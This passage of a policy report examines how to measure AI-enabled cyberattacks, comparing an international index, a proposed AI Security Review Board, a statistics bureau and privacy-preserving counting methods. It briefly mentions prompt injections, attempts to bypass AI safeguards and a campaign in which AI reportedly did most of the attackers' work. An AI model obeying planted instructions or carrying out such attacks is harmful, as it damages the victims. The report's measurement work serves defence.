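| Sector impact | Anonymised incident data from ISACs; harm to hospitals, charities and local governments | Poorly protected victims keep few records |

The developers' telemetry would also include prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text for an AI system to read. The index should count these separately because they are mostly attacks on AI systems. Their number could rise only because companies use more AI agents, even if attackers had become no better at breaking into ordinary networks.

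The signs in attacks come closest to measuring uplift, as the white paper predicts. But measuring uplift requires a comparison with similar attacks carried out without AI, which the paper's list of inputs doesn't include. The sector records could fill a different gap by covering organisations that can't afford security firms' services, since those firms' figures come from paying customers.

INTAiC will periodically combine data that its partners already publish or choose to contribute, rather than exchange data in real time. Each partner will keep control of its own data. This approach avoids many of the legal obstacles to sharing and lets organisations from many countries take part without waiting for new laws.

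However, the index will inherit its partners' choices and mistakes. The white paper itself credits its figure of an 89% rise in AI-enabled operations to "consolidated industry telemetry", but the only reference it gives is CrowdStrike's report. A reader who saw the figure in both places might mistake one company's count for two independent findings. The index could prevent this by giving the original source of every figure and stating what that source counted.

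In its launch announcement of 8 July, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) named contributing experts from ten organisations, including Microsoft, Orange Cyberdefense and the Cyber Threat Alliance. Of the ten, only Microsoft was a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The Paris Peace Forum did not present the list as complete, but if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't volunteer data, the index will have to rely on their published reports, which cover selected cases.

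The Paris Peace Forum said it would unveil the first index at its annual meeting on 10 and 11 November 2026. The meeting took place, but it is unclear whether the index appeared. Xinhua's *Le Forum de Paris sur la paix appelle à la coopération* (2026) lists technology among the opening day's themes but does not mention the index, though a short report on more than 80 sessions could easily have left it out. For now, the July plan is the only basis for judging the index's method.

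### What a yearly figure can warn of

INTAiC intends to time its publications to the international political calendar. This makes sense for reaching diplomats, but attackers don't follow that calendar. The Forum has already discussed the subject with diplomats at a roundtable it held with the French foreign ministry during the first plenary of the UN's Global Mechanism on the security of information technology, according to a United Nations transcript.

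Suppose the index covers the 12 months to the end of September and comes out in mid-November. The table shows how a sudden, lasting 50% rise in attacks would appear in the next index, depending on when the rise began.

| Start of the rise | Increase in the yearly total | Time from the rise to publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | 50% | 13.5 months |
| 1 April | 25% | 7.5 months |
| 1 August | 8% | 3.5 months |

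A rise that begins in the last two months of a reporting year reaches readers soonest, but it is also the hardest to recognise because the annual figure includes ten ordinary months. Readers might dismiss an 8% increase and have to wait another year for the full picture. By then, open-weight models could well have caught up with the best closed ones and made the same offensive capability widely available.

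Including monthly figures in the yearly index would show when a rise began, but readers would still not learn of it until the index was published. INTAiC could update some inputs more often with little effort, including EPSS scores and CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

A single combined number would also hide which inputs had changed. If each of the five inputs starts at 100 and attempts to bypass safeguards triple while the other four stay the same, the average rises to 140. It would also reach 140 if all five inputs rose by 40%, which would be far more alarming. The index's publisher therefore needs to report the components along with any total.

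A yearly index is better suited to slow changes, such as the shift towards open-weight models or towards attacks that need less human direction. The white paper distinguishes three kinds of use: assistive, in which people direct each step; agentic, in which a system chains tasks together with partial autonomy; and fully autonomous, which it describes as uncommon in real attacks. If the agentic share of well-documented cases rose from 10% to 30% over three years, governments would have reason to change training and budgets. Yearly figures would be frequent enough for this, since most budgets are set yearly.

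The index may also increase the number of cases reported. Billois, the Wavestone consultant, hopes that shared categories will give every organisation a reason to start looking for AI misuse. If they do, organisations will find more of it, and the first few editions will show a rise even if attackers use AI no more than before. INTAiC could ask contributors each year how many cases they examined for AI use, so that readers can see how much of an increase comes from more checking.

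Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that participants in President Emmanuel Macron's AI talks in Paris backed quicker sharing of alerts about serious incidents. Such alerts would help future targets, but they could be used to measure attackers' progress only if somebody recorded them consistently.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Statistics can show that attacks have become faster, but investigators have to reconstruct individual cases to find out why. For about three years, the United States had a public body for this, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Established in 2022, it brought together officials and people from private companies to review major incidents.

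Its best-known investigation concerned an intrusion at Microsoft in 2023. Hackers backed by the Chinese state had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016 and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The forged tokens let them read email at the US State and Commerce departments, among other victims. The State Department noticed in June 2023 because it paid for detailed logs of who had opened which messages. Many other customers had no such logs, so they had little chance of detecting the intrusion on their own.

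The board published its report in April 2024 and blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". As Egan and Nie recount, Microsoft accepted responsibility and said it was adopting all 16 recommendations addressed to it. The report gave other companies a public account of what had gone wrong, which a private investigation would probably not have done. But the board could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key, because nobody had kept the evidence.

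The report came about ten months after the discovery, which is reasonable for a thorough investigation but too slow for a warning. The board also completed only three reviews while it existed. The presidential order that created it required it to begin with the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, but the board first reviewed a flaw in the Log4j software and never reported on SolarWinds.

Egan and Nie list the board's other weaknesses as limited resources, part-time members and the lack of subpoena power. Because the board could not order people to hand over evidence, it depended on the companies it was examining to cooperate. Microsoft did, but another company could have refused.

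The Trump administration dissolved the board in January 2025 as part of a wider closure of advisory committees, which it described as "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telephone companies, and never finished. An executive order had created the board, so the next administration could end it without asking Congress.

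### An AI Security Review Board

Egan and Nie propose a successor that would investigate AI's role in real incidents, starting with cyberattacks. It would be independent, with dedicated funding and full-time members from government, the technology industry and civil society. It would have subpoena power and publish its findings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center would continue their work, but neither has subpoena power or specialises in public investigations of this kind.

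Subpoena power would matter most when different parties hold different parts of the evidence. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic had the attackers' requests, the victims had records of the intrusions, and outsiders had neither. A board with subpoena power could have demanded both, then checked the estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and compared the time each step took with the time it took in similar attacks without AI. No voluntary exchange now proposed would require a company to reveal that much.

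Egan and Nie rightly consider the board even more necessary for open-weight models. But a subpoena would achieve less in these cases, because the developer has no logs to hand over and is often a Chinese company outside US jurisdiction. If the attacker rented computers from an American cloud provider, the board could ask that provider for records.

Public blame can also discourage candour. Egan and Nie want public findings to hold companies accountable, as in the Microsoft case. But victims' lawyers already discourage written reports for fear of lawsuits, and a board that published lists of errors would give them another reason. Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board, which was partly inspired by the American one, conducts no-fault reviews. One compromise is the US approach to aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board publishes the causes of crashes but the law forbids using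 its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Choosing some attacks at random would make a board's investigations more useful for measuring trends. The most notorious attacks alone would add little, because they are few and unusual. Suppose CISA receives thousands of reports a year under CIRCIA, and the board examines 60 of them, chosen at random, and finds firm evidence of AI use in 12. The estimated share would be 20%, plus or minus about ten percentage points. That is too imprecise to detect a small change, but the same 60 cases would show how often victims miss AI use and how often they wrongly report it. Analysts need both error rates to correct the much larger set of ordinary reports.

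Sixty careful investigations a year would cost far more than the old board's three reviews did in total. A shorter examination, limited to the timing of each step and the evidence of AI use, might be enough for most of the randomly selected cases.

### Two plans for official statistics

In 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security brought together security chiefs, insurers and other specialists to design a proposed national collection of incident records, the Cyber Incident Data and Analysis Repository. Companies would contribute anonymised records voluntarily, insurers could use them to price policies, and other firms could learn which defences worked.

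The group agreed on 16 categories of data, including the timeline of the incident, its causes, how the victim detected it and what it cost. These categories covered nearly everything needed for early warning except evidence of AI use. The department held a workshop on the repository in 2016, but the plan never led to a lasting public dataset. No law required anyone to contribute, so companies could use others' records without supplying their own.

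In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to develop a national cyber strategy, recommended creating a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. The bureau would collect data and publish figures for policymakers, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for employment. A 2021 Senate bill would have placed it in the Department of Homeland Security and required companies that sell incident response or cyber insurance to send it data every 180 days.

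Collecting data from these companies has an advantage over collecting it from victims, because a few dozen firms handle a large number of cases. The bureau could have taught them to use the same definitions and checked whether the same firms reported each time. But it would have missed victims who had no insurance and repaired their systems themselves, and it would also have faced the problem of unwritten reports.

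Congress did not pass the bill. CIRCIA, which it enacted in 2022, will produce many records, but CISA will have to use them to help victims and warn others as well as to compile statistics. During a large attack, its staff will reasonably put the emergency first. A statistical agency has no emergencies to handle, so it can publish on fixed dates, and a fixed schedule makes it harder for officials to delay an unwelcome figure.

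The repository failed because no one was required to contribute, and the bureau failed because it had too little support in Congress. The measurements themselves were possible in both cases. Both plans also relied on companies sending their records to a central body. There are now practical ways to calculate many of the same totals without moving the records.

### Adding up counts

The simplest method is for each company to publish a monthly count of attacks in agreed categories. Companies that consider their counts secret can jointly calculate a total without revealing their individual figures.

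Suppose firms A, B and C handled 60, 50 and 30 attacks. Each pair of firms secretly agrees on a random number, which one firm adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own.

| Firm | True count | Adjustments | Number it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | + 417 − 902 | −425 |
| B | 50 | − 417 + 268 | −99 |
| C | 30 | − 268 + 902 | 664 |
| Total | 140 | 0 | 140 |

Each published number is useless on its own, but the random parts cancel when the numbers are added, so the total is correct. The method needs at least three firms, because with only two, each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's.

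The total still counts an attack twice if two firms worked on it. To correct this, the firms have to know how many cases they have in common.

### Finding the overlap between two lists

Private set intersection lets two organisations find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. The version described here reveals only the number of shared entries, which is enough to estimate how many attacks neither organisation recorded.

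The firms first agree how to name a case, for example by the victim's company registration number and the month of the attack. A public formula turns each name into a number. Exchanging these numbers directly would not be safe, because either firm could run the formula on every registered company and look for matches. Each firm therefore disguises the numbers with a secret of its own:

1. Firm A raises each number to a secret power *a* and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. It sends the results to firm B.
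2. Firm B raises what it receives to its own secret power *b*, takes the remainder again, shuffles the list and returns it.
3. Firm B also disguises its own list with *b* and sends it to A, which adds its secret power *a*.
4. Firm A counts how many numbers appear on both doubly disguised lists.

The order of the two powers makes no difference, so a case on both lists ends up as the same number. For example, suppose the prime is 23, *a* = 3, *b* = 5, and the formula gives one victim the number 4. If A goes first, 4 becomes 18 and then 3, and if B goes first, it becomes 12 and then 3. A different victim with the number 9 ends up as 6, so it does not match. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small, but real systems use numbers so large that no known method can recover the originals in a reasonable time. Because B shuffled the list, A learns how many of its cases match but not which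 ones.

Suppose A and B have the lists from the earlier capture-recapture example, with 60 and 50 cases and 10 in common, which imply about 300 attacks in all. The next year both lists are half as long again, at 90 and 75. The overlap helps to show why:

| Shared cases in the second year | Estimated attacks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 450 | Attacks rose by half |
| 22 or 23 | About 300 | Both firms detected a larger share |

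If the firms' lists are reasonably independent, the overlap can therefore show whether attacks rose or detection improved. These lists are too short to tell with confidence, because chance could easily change the overlap by four or more cases. With lists ten times as long, the overlap would be about 150 or 225, depending on the cause, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

### Linking a developer's records to victims' records

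A related method can also add up a figure attached to each shared entry. Google released free software for this in 2019. The method could help measure uplift, because AI developers know who used a model and incident-response firms know how long attacks took.

Suppose an AI developer lists 200 organisations that banned accounts had targeted. An incident-response firm has recorded the time from entry to data theft in 500 cases, and the average is 150 minutes. Without either company showing the other its list, the protocol finds that 40 organisations are on both lists and that their times total 2,400 minutes, an average of 60 minutes. The average for the other 460 cases is then about 158 minutes.

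A difference that large would deserve attention but would not prove that AI caused the greater speed, because the two groups of attackers may also differ in skill. Undetected AI use among the other 460 cases would narrow the gap. A different attacker might have broken into some of the 40 organisations, so the two companies should also match the month.

### What these methods can't prevent

The matching is exact, so small differences in recording can prevent a match. If one firm dates an attack to 31 March, when the intruder entered, and another to 2 April, when the victim noticed, their records will not match, which inflates the estimate. The firms need to agree on the same rule for dates and the same company numbers before they begin.

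False contributions are harder to deal with. If firm B added 50 invented victims to its 50 real ones, the overlap would stay at 10 and the estimate would double from 300 to 600. A security vendor might gain from an alarming figure, and the disguise that protects real victims would also hide the invented ones. A company could also leave out embarrassing cases. An auditor could visit each contributor and compare a random sample of entries with the case files, but then at least one outsider would see some records.

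The protocol can also reveal a victim if a participant abuses it. A firm that submits a list with one name learns from the answer, 0 or 1, whether the other firm has handled that victim. It can learn the same thing by running the protocol twice with lists that differ by one name. Participants should set a minimum length for lists and limit how often anyone can run a comparison.

Published totals can also identify a victim when a category contains very few attacks. Statisticians often suppress such small counts or add a little random noise to every figure. Noise of about three attacks either way would hardly matter for a monthly count of 120, which already varies by about 11 by chance, but it would make a count of three nearly useless. Attacks on small towns and rare kinds of attack would therefore be harder to study.

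Approved researchers could work with full records in a secure setting to answer questions that require them, such as whether attackers have changed the order of their steps. They could also notice mislabelled cases, which no calculation on disguised numbers would reveal. The US government already runs research data centres where researchers analyse confidential business and household data, and staff check the results before they are released. Approval can take months, so this arrangement suits careful studies of uplift better than monthly monitoring.

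### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Speed | Coverage | Independence | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTAiC's index | Yearly | International, but only what partners publish or volunteer | Run by a non-profit; contributors choose their data | Following slow changes in how attackers use AI |
| AI Security Review Board | Months for each case | A few US attacks in depth | Strong if a law fixes its funding and powers | Verifying AI use and explaining its effect |
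| Bureau of Cyber Statistics | Every six months under the 2021 bill | Clients of US insurers and incident-response firms | Strong if protected like other statistical agencies | Measuring sustained rises |
| Joint counts on private data | Monthly or faster | Firms that agree to take part | Depends on who runs and audits them | Detecting a sudden rise |

Of these proposals, only joint counts could reliably detect a sudden rise before open-weight models gain the abilities that caused it. They would first need a baseline of perhaps a year, and the same firms would have to keep contributing. A rise that began before the baseline was complete would be difficult to interpret.

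The proposals would work better together than as alternatives. A statistical bureau could produce the monthly counts, and a review board could investigate a random sample of the counted cases. INTAiC could then compare the American results with other countries'. An increase only in the United States might come from a change in US reporting, but that explanation would be less plausible if several countries with different laws saw a similar increase.

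Public bodies would also need their own technical staff. CyberScoop noted concerns that US agencies relied too heavily on AI companies to explain the technology and its threats. Egan and Nie's demand for full-time specialists addresses this problem, although they can usually earn more at the companies they would investigate.

Two firms with similar customers could start a trial of private set intersection without a new agency. They would need an agreed way to identify cases and a lawyer's approval. Commercial obstacles may be greater than technical ones, because the first result would be an estimate of how many attacks neither firm had detected.
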